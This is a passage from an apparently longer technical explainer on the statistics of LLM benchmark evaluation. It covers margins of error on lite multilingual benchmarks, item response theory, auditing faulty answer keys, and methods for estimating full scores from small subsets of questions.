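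The mixture of culturally sensitive and agnostic questions affects rankings as well as scores. In each language, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions and then on each kind separately. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the agnostic ones. They conclude that cultural knowledge strongly influences the rankings. But some of the difference comes from the set-up. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the labelled questions, so the agnostic and overall rankings are based mostly on the same answers, while the sensitive set is smaller and noisier. The result is good evidence that the mixture affects rankings, but weaker evidence of how much of the change is due to culture.

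Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions separately. On the lite version, this is sound advice for an average over many languages but not for a single language. Each half has 200 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of 5.5 points. The difference between the halves has a margin of nearly 8 points, which pairing can't reduce because the questions are different. A model that scores 82% on the agnostic half in Swahili and 76% on the sensitive half may therefore have no cultural weakness.

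### What a table of lite scores can settle

A recent example shows how developers use such scores. A.X K2 is a large open-weight model from SK Telecom, a Korean telecommunications company. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with its predecessor and six other models on Global-MMLU Lite in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Each model answered 400 questions per language once, with reasoning switched on. The counts of correct answers below follow from the published percentages:

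| Model | Average score | Correct out of 1,600 | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.88 | 1,470 | 3.00 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 90.94 | 1,455 | 4.25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 90.62 | 1,450 | 3.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.31 | 1,445 | 2.50 |
| A.X K2 | 87.56 | 1,401 | 4.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87.31 | 1,397 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 86.81 | 1,389 | 6.25 |
| A.X K1 | 77.75 | 1,244 | 21.50 |

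Qwen3.5 leads Nemotron 3 Ultra by 0.94 points, or 15 of 1,600 answers. If all the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.99 points, which is larger than the lead, so the order is unsettled. A more careful calculation would need the individual answers. Pairing the two models' answers would reduce the error, while accounting for the 1,600 items being only 400 questions in four languages would increase it. These corrections would be unlikely to make the lead conclusive. The top four models are within 1.6 points of each other, and the test can't rank them reliably.

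SK Telecom describes A.X K2 as "ahead of" DeepSeek-V4 Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. This matches the table, but the lead over MiniMax-M2.7 is four answers out of 1,600, which is almost no evidence of which model would do better on other questions of the same kind.

The comparison between the two SK Telecom models is much firmer. A.X K1 scored 89.50% in English and 68.00% in Japanese, while A.X K2 scored 89.75% and 85.75%. With English almost unchanged, the gain of nearly 18 points in Japanese is far too large to be due to chance on 400 questions. This result is emphasised in the main text of the report, and the full table is in an appendix.

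The last column needs more caution for the other models. SK Telecom calls GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 the most consistent across languages, with gaps of 2.50 and 3.00 points between their best and worst scores. But a model that was equally good in all four languages would still show a gap, because each score has some error. At 90% accuracy with 400 questions, that gap would average about 3 points if the errors were independent, and somewhat less because the questions are parallel. Gaps of 2.50, 3.00 and 4.00 points are therefore too close to show that one model is more consistent than another.

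A "multilingual" average also depends on which languages it includes. SK Telecom left out Korean because other tests in the report already covered it, and used none of the lower-resource languages in the lite version. The results don't show how these models handle Swahili or Yoruba, where large differences would be more likely.

### High scores and public answers

Four of the eight models scored above 90%, which leaves little room for better models to score higher (a *ceiling effect*). If two models this strong get different results on only 6% of the questions, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,700 independent questions, over ten times as many as the lite version has per language.

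Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier project that re-annotated 3,000 English MMLU questions by hand to find faulty ones. Translation can carry these faults into every language, add new ones, or change how hard a question is. As scores approach 100%, faulty questions account for a larger share of the errors, and a higher score has less to do with knowledge.

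Public answers are another reason to distrust high scores. The English MMLU appeared in 2020, and anyone can download the translated questions and their answers. If these are in a model's training text, the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. A lite version drawn from a public benchmark has the same problem. Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months to reduce the risk, but this only delays exposure. INCLUDE also takes 39.8% of its questions from earlier benchmarks, so many were already public.

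A newer benchmark, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026), deals with both problems by keeping only hard items and not publishing them. It was made at the language-services company RWS and tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. It isn't a lite version, because it doesn't try to reproduce the score of a larger test. But its grammar part has just 100 sentences per language, and it shows what a small test can gain and lose by selecting for difficulty.

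The task is to judge whether a sentence contains an error. Three professional linguists per language wrote candidate sentences testing grammatical features that English lacks, such as the Khmer classifiers that accompany counted nouns. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five fixed models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it without seeing which models had misjudged it, and about 83% of the candidates passed. From the remaining 110 to 140 sentences in each language, Burkert and colleagues kept 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones. They chose the sentences that the most models had misjudged, then adjusted the selection so that the correct and incorrect sentences were similar in length.

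Burkert and colleagues score this test with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. The best of the 53 models reached only 0.36, which corresponds to at most 68% correct answers on a balanced set. Each language has only 100 items, however, so the margin of error for a single language is about 9 percentage points at 68% accuracy.

Because the test selects the hardest items, its scores don't measure how often a model misjudges ordinary sentences. A sentence that every model judged correctly could never enter the test. The scores also can't be compared between languages, since the hardest Finnish sentences that three linguists found may be harder or easier than the hardest Fijian ones. Burkert and colleagues point out that there is no shared standard of difficulty.

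The selection also puts the five models on the panel at a disadvantage, because the linguists chose sentences to fool them. Burkert and colleagues measured this by rescoring all models on items that had qualified without relying on a given model family's answers. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Newer xAI models had lower scores on the full test even though only an older one had been on the panel, which suggests that related models share weaknesses. The effect was negligible for Google (+0.02) and OpenAI (−0.01), whose models lead the grammar ranking. The same bias can arise whenever test questions are selected using earlier models' answers.

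Keeping the sentences private makes them less likely to leak into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty items, comparing two models answer by answer or running the test on their own models. Users have to trust the company that keeps the sentences, since the few published examples show only part of its work.

### Quick checks and published scores

Benchmark makers justify lite versions mainly by their speed. Romanou and colleagues describe INCLUDE-Lite as a tool for rapid assessment and recommend it where resources are limited. This is a strong argument during development, because a bug in the training data or a broken prompt can lower a model's score in a language by 10 or 20 points, and a few hundred questions are enough to detect a drop that large.

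Lite benchmarks are also useful for research on large effects. Kang and colleagues used the 257 STEM questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite to study why reasoning models do worse in some languages. Qwen3-4B scored 77.0% in English and 53.6% in Swahili. When they inserted a correct English translation of each question at the start of the model's reasoning, the Swahili score rose to 73.5%. This suggests that the model failed more at understanding the questions than at reasoning about them. With 257 questions, a single score has a margin of about 5 points, which is small compared with the 20-point rise in Swahili but too large to show that the model reasons better in German, where it scored 77.8%, than in English.

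Using a lite score as the headline result is riskier, especially if the developer has already used the same questions to choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints on MMLU-ProX-Lite in one language, and any two of them disagree on 17% of the items. The highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 2.2 points above the average by luck alone. If the developer publishes that score, it will overstate the model's performance, even though no questions leaked and nobody cheated.

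If the lite version is a random part of the full benchmark, researchers can get around this problem cheaply by choosing the winner on the lite version and reporting its result on the full one. In the earlier example, with GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and 1,000 tokens per answer, twenty lite runs in all 29 languages and one full run of the winner would cost about $27,300, compared with $273,000 for twenty full runs. The lite questions make up only 5% of the full set, so luck on them would raise the final score by about 0.1 points.

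A group that needs a model for Hindi can do the same on a smaller scale. At those prices, testing ten candidates on the 588 Hindi lite questions costs about $235. If two are too close to separate, running both on the full Hindi set adds $940, which brings the total to a quarter of what ten full runs would cost. This doesn't work with Global-MMLU Lite because its full version has a different mixture of questions, so two models may rank differently on the two versions even when the scores are precise.

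## Item response theory: measuring questions as well as models

A lite benchmark keeps scores comparable by giving every model the same questions, but that isn't always possible. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals, which can't share patient data and so have to test models on their own records. Suppose model A scores 73% at one hospital and model B scores 50% at another. A may be the better model, or B may have had harder questions, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

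*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate each test taker's ability from each question's properties by estimating both together from the same response matrix.

### Three curves

The simplest version, the *one-parameter* or *Rasch* model, gives each item a difficulty *b* and each language model an ability θ (theta). The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

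`P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ−b)))`

When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. A higher difficulty, *b*, moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. Chess ratings use a similar formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

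In the hospital example, suppose A's questions all have difficulty −1 and B's all have difficulty 1. A's score of 73% then implies an ability of 0, and B's score of 50% implies an ability of 1. B is the better model, and would have scored 88% on A's questions.

Truong and colleagues tested this correction by scoring a model on subsets of 100 easy or 100 hard questions. The IRT estimates stayed close to the model's ability on the whole dataset, while the average scores were often far from it.

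When all models answer the same questions, the Rasch model produces the same ranking as accuracy, because its ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. In a summary of their work, Truong and colleagues report identical rankings on one dataset and a correlation of 0.99 between ability and average score.

The *two-parameter* model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

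`P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))`

At the item's difficulty, the slope of the curve is *a*/4. An item with a high *a* separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it, while on an item with a low *a*, strong models do only slightly better than weak ones. A correct answer now counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. IRT ability is therefore a different quantity from accuracy, and, as *Position* (2025) warns, two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities.

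The *three-parameter* model adds a guessing parameter *c*, which keeps the curve from falling to zero:

`P = c + (1−c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))`

With four answer options, *c* is about 0.25. It can be lower if one wrong option is especially tempting. This table gives the chance of a correct answer to an item of difficulty 0:

| Model's ability | One parameter | Two parameters, a = 1.5 | Three parameters, a = 1.5, c = 0.25 |
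|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 29% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 39% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 96% |

These models come from educational testing, where Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) credits Lalor and colleagues (2016) with first using IRT ability estimates instead of accuracy to evaluate language-processing systems. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied IRT to a public leaderboard with 161 systems and 11,873 reading-comprehension questions. They ranked the systems on two separate samples of questions and checked how well the two rankings agreed. The two rankings agreed better when based on IRT than when based on accuracy, especially with small samples, although Rodriguez and colleagues call the improvement modest.

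### How much one answer tells

An answer is useful for measuring ability if the chance of getting it right changes quickly with ability. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the curve is *aP*(1−*P*). The answer also has random variation, with variance *P*(1−*P*), as in the margin-of-error formula. *Item information* is the squared slope divided by the variance:

`I = [aP(1−P)]² / [P(1−P)] = a²P(1−P)`

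For an item with *a* = 1.5 and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, *P* is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. For a model two units stronger, *P* is 0.95 and the information is only 0.10. The stronger model nearly always answers correctly, so an evaluator could predict its answer without running it.

Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty items at the model's level give a total of 11.25 and a standard error of 0.30. Twenty items that are two units too easy give a standard error of 0.70, and it would take 111 of them to reach 0.30. Items that are two units too hard are equally uninformative if guessing is impossible.

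Guessing makes hard items even less useful. With four options, the information from an item at the model's level falls from 0.56 to 0.34. For a model two units below the item's difficulty, it falls from 0.10 to about 0.01, because a correct answer is probably luck. With ten options, as many MMLU-ProX questions have, the information for that weaker model is about 0.03. In a language where most models score close to chance, a short test therefore needs easier questions than a short test in English would.

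A tester can turn an ability into a benchmark score by averaging *P* over every item in the full benchmark. Suppose all items have *a* = 1.5 and their difficulties follow a bell curve centred on the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An error of 0.30 in ability then becomes an error of about 6 points in the score. Twenty random items would give an error of 11 points, and the tester would need about 60 to reduce it to 6. This threefold reduction in items assumes that the tester already knows every item's parameters exactly.

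It also assumes that the tester knows roughly how able the model is. The best items for an 8-billion-parameter model are too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra. A fixed subset, like those *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) builds from IRT parameters, has to cover a range of abilities, while an adaptive test can adjust the difficulty as the answers come in.

### Fitting the parameters

Neither abilities nor difficulties are known at the start. One way to find both is to alternate between them, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do for the two-parameter model in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. The program starts with rough values. It holds the item parameters fixed and finds the ability that makes each model's row of answers most likely, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the parameters that make each item's column most likely. It repeats the two steps until the values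 stop changing.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the new values fit the models' answers equally well. Testers usually set the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation of abilities to 1. This can mislead when they fit each language separately. The mean ability will be 0 in both Hindi and Yoruba, even if every model is much weaker in Yoruba. Comparing abilities between languages requires linking the scales, for example with items that are equally difficult in both.

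Estimating each ability separately can bias the item parameters. The standard method in educational testing, *marginal maximum likelihood*, avoids this by averaging over all possible abilities, usually assuming they follow a bell curve. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, which shows how uncertain they are but takes a lot of computing. *Variational inference*, which Rodriguez and colleagues used, replaces the exact calculation with a faster approximation. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the parameters from the answers of only 12 models.

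If every model gets a question right, the data show that it is easy, but the program cannot estimate how easy. The same problem arises with questions that every model gets wrong. Bulut analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on 500 programming tasks, 27 of which were not solved in any run.

### How many source models it takes

An exam board can calibrate a question on thousands of pupils, but few benchmarks have answers from thousands of models. Under the Rasch model, each source model's answer provides at most 0.25 units of information about an item's difficulty, so with *M* source models the standard error of the difficulty is at least 2/√*M*. This minimum is 0.33 for the 36 models that Xuan and colleagues ran on MMLU-ProX, 0.20 for 100 models and 0.10 for 400. An error of 0.33 in difficulty changes a predicted chance of a correct answer near 50% by about 8 percentage points.

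Bulut's simulations are consistent with this. With 27 to 54 simulated test takers and a one-parameter model, the estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. The correlation was high partly because the true difficulties were widely spread, and a typical error would still be about 0.4 units. Such estimates are good enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but not to rank two items of similar difficulty.

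Discrimination is harder to estimate because it depends on how answers change across the whole range of abilities. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model. They suspect that they had too few language models: there were 172, and not all of them had answered every question. Bulut found that the two-parameter model fitted the coding data better than the Rasch model, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995, so the extra parameter hardly changed the ranking.

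Errors in estimated discrimination do more harm when choosing a subset of items than they do in a ranking. If a tester keeps the items with the highest estimated discrimination, many of those estimates will be too high by chance, so the subset will be less informative than the formula predicts.

Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add another test taker. Running 100 new models on the full MMLU-ProX would cost about $1.4 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's price in the earlier example. Smaller models cost much less. Published answers cost nothing, but Rodriguez and colleagues note that often only a benchmark's organisers have models' answers to individual items.

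### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this cost with *amortised calibration*, which predicts a question's difficulty from its wording. The language model Llama-3-8B converts each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts that list into a difficulty. The fitting program looks for the formula that makes the source models' answers most likely, rather than estimating each question's difficulty separately. The formula can then predict a new question's difficulty without any answers from source models.

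They tested the method on 22 datasets and measured how well it predicted held-out answers. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary Rasch calibration averaged 0.83, and the predicted difficulties did about as well. But the AUC mainly reflects whether the method can tell easy questions from hard ones, so it doesn't show that the individual difficulties are precise enough for choosing items.

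Truong and colleagues also trained a model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. The questions came within 0.15 units of the target on average, but only according to the same difficulty predictor. A more independent check used real answers to generated questions about AI safety. For eight models that were not used in the calibration, abilities measured on the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities measured on the original ones. With only eight models, this shows little more than that the two tests broadly agree.

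For a multilingual benchmark, predicting difficulty would be most valuable in languages where few models have been tested, but it may also be least reliable there. The prediction depends on how well Llama-3-8B represents the text, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that poor representations can lead to wrong difficulty estimates. They also suggest that a question may be difficult because the training data contained little similar text. They didn't test this, but if it is right, translating a question into a language with little text online would make it harder even if the translation were perfect.

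### What the models assume

The formulas above describe each model with a single ability. Truong and colleagues found that this worked fairly well across their 22 datasets, but giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.87. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that describing how 192 models answered eight safety benchmarks required three abilities. A single ability is even less plausible across languages, since a model can be strong in French and weak in Zulu. Giving each model a separate ability for each language solves that problem, but then only the model's answers in a language directly measure its ability in that language.

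IRT also assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent, given its ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence that this assumption fails. Translations of the same question are an obvious case, because a gap in one model's knowledge can affect its answers in every language. The difficulty parameters account only for a question being hard for all models. Adding up the information from translations as if they were independent therefore makes the standard error too small, as it does for plain accuracy.

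The source models aren't independent either, because many share training data or descend from the same base model. Responses from a hundred models in five families may provide little more information about a question than responses from a few dozen unrelated models.

Finally, an item has to keep the same parameters for every model tested. A question is easier for a model that saw the answer in training, and changing the prompt can change its difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards and found systematic differences in ability between the two ways of running the test. Dhar and colleagues used about 100 models to test whether questions keep their difficulty when translated.

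Even if all these assumptions hold, the fitting program can still get the parameters wrong. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulations, where the true values are known. Across 18,000 conditions, they took realistic item parameters and abilities from six benchmarks, generated answers under three IRT models and tried to recover the parameters with four fitting methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network like the one Zhou and colleagues used.

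The classical methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size but gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Model abilities often form clusters, for instance one of small models and one of large ones. Human abilities aren't always normally distributed either. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) found substantial departures in more than half of 504 datasets, though these mostly didn't greatly affect reliability. But those studies didn't combine few test takers with very many items, as model evaluations do.

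The simulated answers followed the IRT formulas, so the errors Jiang and colleagues found came from the fitting alone. Real answers also break some of the assumptions, which can only add to the errors. According to Bulut, they found that 30 test takers were too few to recover item parameters well, and they recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the same program recovers its parameters. This check takes little compute because it doesn't require running any language models.

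### Finding faulty questions

IRT can help find faulty questions even when its parameters are too imprecise for choosing a subset. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected sixty questions by hand and found many more errors among those with negative discrimination, where the chance of a correct answer falls as ability rises.

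Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a search for wrong answer keys. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the items were ordinary multiple-choice questions, and others asked which of several replies to a user was best. Their model has a fourth parameter, a ceiling *d*, which is the chance that an extremely strong model agrees with the key:

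`P = c + (d−c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))`

They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models did better, so that faulty items would have less influence. Then they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling *d* set to 1, which makes the curve rise with ability, and once with it set to 0, which makes the curve fall. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better, because this means that stronger models are less likely to give the official answer.

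Land and Bikel flagged 874 items this way. One counted as correct a reply claiming that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to labels that GPT-5.4 produced by weighing the judgments of several strong models. Those labels aren't fully independent evidence, because the method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key. If a plausible wrong answer fooled the strong models, a correct key would look faulty. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review, not as corrections.

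Much of the benefit is available without IRT. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 95% for the full method.

The audit also needs fewer models than precise calibration does. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. The 36 models that Xuan and colleagues ran on MMLU-ProX might be enough to find many of its faulty questions, including those that are faulty in only one language because of a bad translation. But Land and Bikel didn't test translated benchmarks, and the method would work poorly in a language where even the best models are mostly guessing.

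## Fixed subsets chosen from earlier models' answers

A response matrix can help identify redundant questions as well as faulty ones. Suppose every earlier model got two questions either both right or both wrong. A new model will probably do the same, so a tester can ask only one of them and count it twice. Several methods use this idea to choose a fixed subset of a benchmark, and some then use a statistical model to estimate the full score from the answers to that subset.

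### Anchor Points: one question per group

The simplest version comes from Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*. This made-up response matrix has five source models and six items:

| Source model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
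| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first step is to measure the distance between two items by counting the models that got one right and the other wrong. Items 1 and 2 are 0 apart, items 1 and 3 are 1 apart, and items 1 and 4 are 2 apart.

The next step is to decide how many questions the short test can have, say three. A clustering program called *k-medoids* then looks for three items, chosen so that every other item is as close as possible to one of them. It finds the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, represented by items 1, 4 and 6. An item that represents a group is here called an *anchor item*.

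The new model then answers only the three anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If the model gets item 1 right and items 4 and 6 wrong, its estimated score is 50%. A plain average of the three answers would give 33%.

For the source models, this rule gives the exact scores of A, B, C and D, but it gives E 17% instead of 33%, because E got item 3 right but missed item 1. The error can be larger for a new model. One that gets only item 1 right has a true score of 17%, but the rule estimates 50%. The method works only if the new model's answers follow the same pattern as the source models' answers.

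Vivek and colleagues used the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which is more detailed than whether the model answered correctly. They called two items close if these probabilities rose and fell together across models. They tested the method on six English language-understanding datasets with 87 combinations of model and prompt, using ten randomly chosen combinations as sources and ranking the other 77 with between 1 and 30 items. Kendall's correlation with the full ranking, averaged over these test sizes, was about 0.61 for weighted anchor items and 0.53 for random ones.

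Grouping questions by their wording needs no source models, but choosing items this way with a general-purpose text encoder gave an average correlation of only 0.33, worse than choosing at random. In a separate analysis of six MMLU subjects, high-school and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair, yet models' results on the two often didn't correlate.

Like Yauney and colleagues, Vivek and colleagues found that the advantage over random sampling fades on longer tests, with ranking accuracy levelling off at around 100 items. They also found a small region of one dataset that the anchor items represented poorly, whichever source models they used. They warn that very small tests can leave out minority parts of the data, such as low-resource languages.

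### tinyBenchmarks: estimating the answers to untested questions

With hundreds of source models, each item has a list of hundreds of right and wrong answers, and some of the similarities between lists are accidental. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) therefore first fits an IRT model with several abilities instead of one. Each item has a discrimination for each ability, which reduces its list of answers to at most 16 numbers. The method then groups items with similar numbers and takes the item nearest the centre of each group, usually 100 items per benchmark.

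It then estimates the full score in two ways. The first is the weighted average of the new model's results on the anchor items, as in Anchor Points. The second combines the model's observed answers on the tested items with predicted chances of a correct answer on the rest, which the IRT formula calculates from the model's estimated abilities. On MMLU, with 100 of about 14,000 items tested, predictions make up more than 99% of the second estimate.

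The two estimates have different weaknesses. The weighted average depends on a small number of answers, while the IRT estimate can be systematically wrong if the IRT model fits badly. The final estimate blends them, giving the weighted average a share of

`λ = b² / ( b² + σ²/(4n) )`

where *b* is the typical error of the IRT predictions, *σ²* is the variance of a single answer and *n* is the number of items tested. The 4 reflects an assumption that anchor items have half the random error of a random sample. If *b* is 2 percentage points and *σ²* is 0.21, as for a model at 70% accuracy, then λ is 0.43 with 100 items and 0.19 with 30. With 100 items, a weighted average of 70% and an IRT estimate of 74% would combine into 72.3%. The more items the model answers, the more the blend relies on its actual answers.

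For most tests, *tinyBenchmarks* used the published answers of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on English tests. It chose items using the answers of three quarters of these models. With 100 MMLU items, its estimates for the most recent models differed from their full scores by 1.9 points on average. For a model with 65% accuracy, 100 random items would be off by about 3.8 points on average, so the method was roughly as accurate as a random sample four times as large. In another test, on randomly selected models, nearly every error was below 4 points.

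Anchor items chosen from raw right and wrong answers became much less accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology and finance, while those chosen from IRT parameters became only slightly less accurate.

### metabench: six benchmarks in 858 questions

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) used far more source models. It used the answers of over 5,000 models to reduce six English benchmarks from 28,632 items in total to 858.

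The first step removed items that over 95% of models got right and items on which a right answer had almost no relation to a model's total score. The second step drew 10,000 random subsets of 350 items for each benchmark and kept the one that best predicted the full scores of models set aside for checking. The third step fitted IRT models, with one ability per benchmark. The fourth step chose the final items by item information, covering weak and strong models as well as average ones. A fitted curve converts the ability estimates back into benchmark scores.

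The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, averaged 1.24 points across the six benchmarks and was 0.58 points for the average score over all six. The mean absolute error on MMLU was 0.97 points, about half that of *tinyBenchmarks*. Kipnis and colleagues argue that 395 models are too few to fit up to 15 abilities reliably. Their own estimates also benefit from using a model's results on one benchmark to help predict its score on another.

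These figures come from favourable conditions. The test models were a tenth of the models on the same leaderboard, chosen to have a similar spread of scores, so many were probably closely related to the source models. Random subsets also did surprisingly well. With 350 items per benchmark, the best random subset had an error of 1.45 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K and 1.20 on MMLU, compared with 1.42 and 1.04 for the IRT method. The IRT method was much better only on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it reduced the error from 1.68 to 0.85.

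Kipnis and colleagues also released a second version, which shares no questions with the first, for people who test the same model repeatedly. A developer who used only the first version could gradually tune a model to its 858 items.

### TailoredBench: a different subset for each model

A single fixed subset has to suit every new model, including those that don't behave like the average source model. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, let the subset depend on the target. Their method, TailoredBench, has four steps:

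1. Choose ten anchor items using all the source models, and have the target model answer them.
2. Find the source models whose answers to these ten items are most like the target's. On GSM8K, this kept 40 source models for each target.
3. Group the whole benchmark again using only those models' answers. The ten items stay as anchors, and the program adds 10 to 30 more.
4. Have the target answer the new items, and estimate its full score.

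The last step adjusts for differences in difficulty within a group. Suppose 80% of the similar models got an anchor item right, but only 60% got its neighbour right. The method adds 0.5 to each share to avoid dividing by zero, then divides the neighbour's by the anchor's, which gives 1.1/1.3 = 0.85. To estimate the target's result on the neighbour, it adds 0.5 to the target's result on the anchor, multiplies by this ratio and subtracts 0.5. If the target gets the anchor right, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.77 instead of 1. If it gets the anchor wrong, the estimate is −0.08, which is not a valid probability, but the method uses these values only in the average over all items.

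Yuan and colleagues tested TailoredBench on five benchmarks with more than 300 models. It reduced the mean absolute error by an average of 31.4% compared with the best of three other methods in each setting. With 20 items, the error fell from 6.0 to 2.0 points on HellaSwag and from 5.5 to 3.5 on GSM8K. The benefit shrinks with longer tests, and with 150 items on HellaSwag, TailoredBench and the *tinyBenchmarks* blend both had an error of 1.2 points.

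A small error in the scores doesn't guarantee a good ranking. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, 40 items gave an error of only 2.2 points but a Kendall correlation of 0.62, so about one pair of models in five was ranked in the wrong order. Tailoring the items to each model also makes models with similar scores harder to compare. Two target models are certain to share only the ten probe items, so a tester loses most of the benefit of pairing their answers.

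### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that these methods are weakest on new models that may be better than any before them, which are the models people most want to test. They compared 11 methods on 18 English language benchmarks and ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with answers from 83 to 448 models per benchmark.

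In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the second, the sources were the weakest half and the targets the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Similar targets, 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
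| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* blend | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With similar targets and 50 items, one of the best methods took a random sample of items and used the source models to learn a formula that converts answers to those items into a full score. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the score matters much more than selecting the items.

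With stronger targets, the same formula was off by 13.6 points, and testing 200 items barely reduced the error. A likely reason is that the formula uses *ridge regression*, which keeps each item's weight small to avoid fitting noise. This pulls every estimate towards the source models' average score. If the source models average 40% and the new model's true score is 80%, the estimate is far too low.

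The *tinyBenchmarks* blend failed less badly, but it lost its advantage over random sampling. With 50 items it was about as accurate as a random sample, and with 200 it was somewhat less accurate. This is compatible with its good results on recent models, because a newer model on a public leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger than all the older ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more often than chance each target model got the same items right and wrong as the source models. For nearly every method except plain random sampling, the error tended to be larger when this agreement was lower. These methods can therefore give a poor estimate for a model with an unusual pattern of strengths, even if its overall score is ordinary.

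### The corrected estimator

The method that Zhang and colleagues recommend is *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW). It starts with a random sample of *n* of the benchmark's *N* items. Using those items, it learns to predict the target's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. It then predicts the target's result on every item, tested or not, and calculates

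`estimate = sample average + (N−n)/N × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)`

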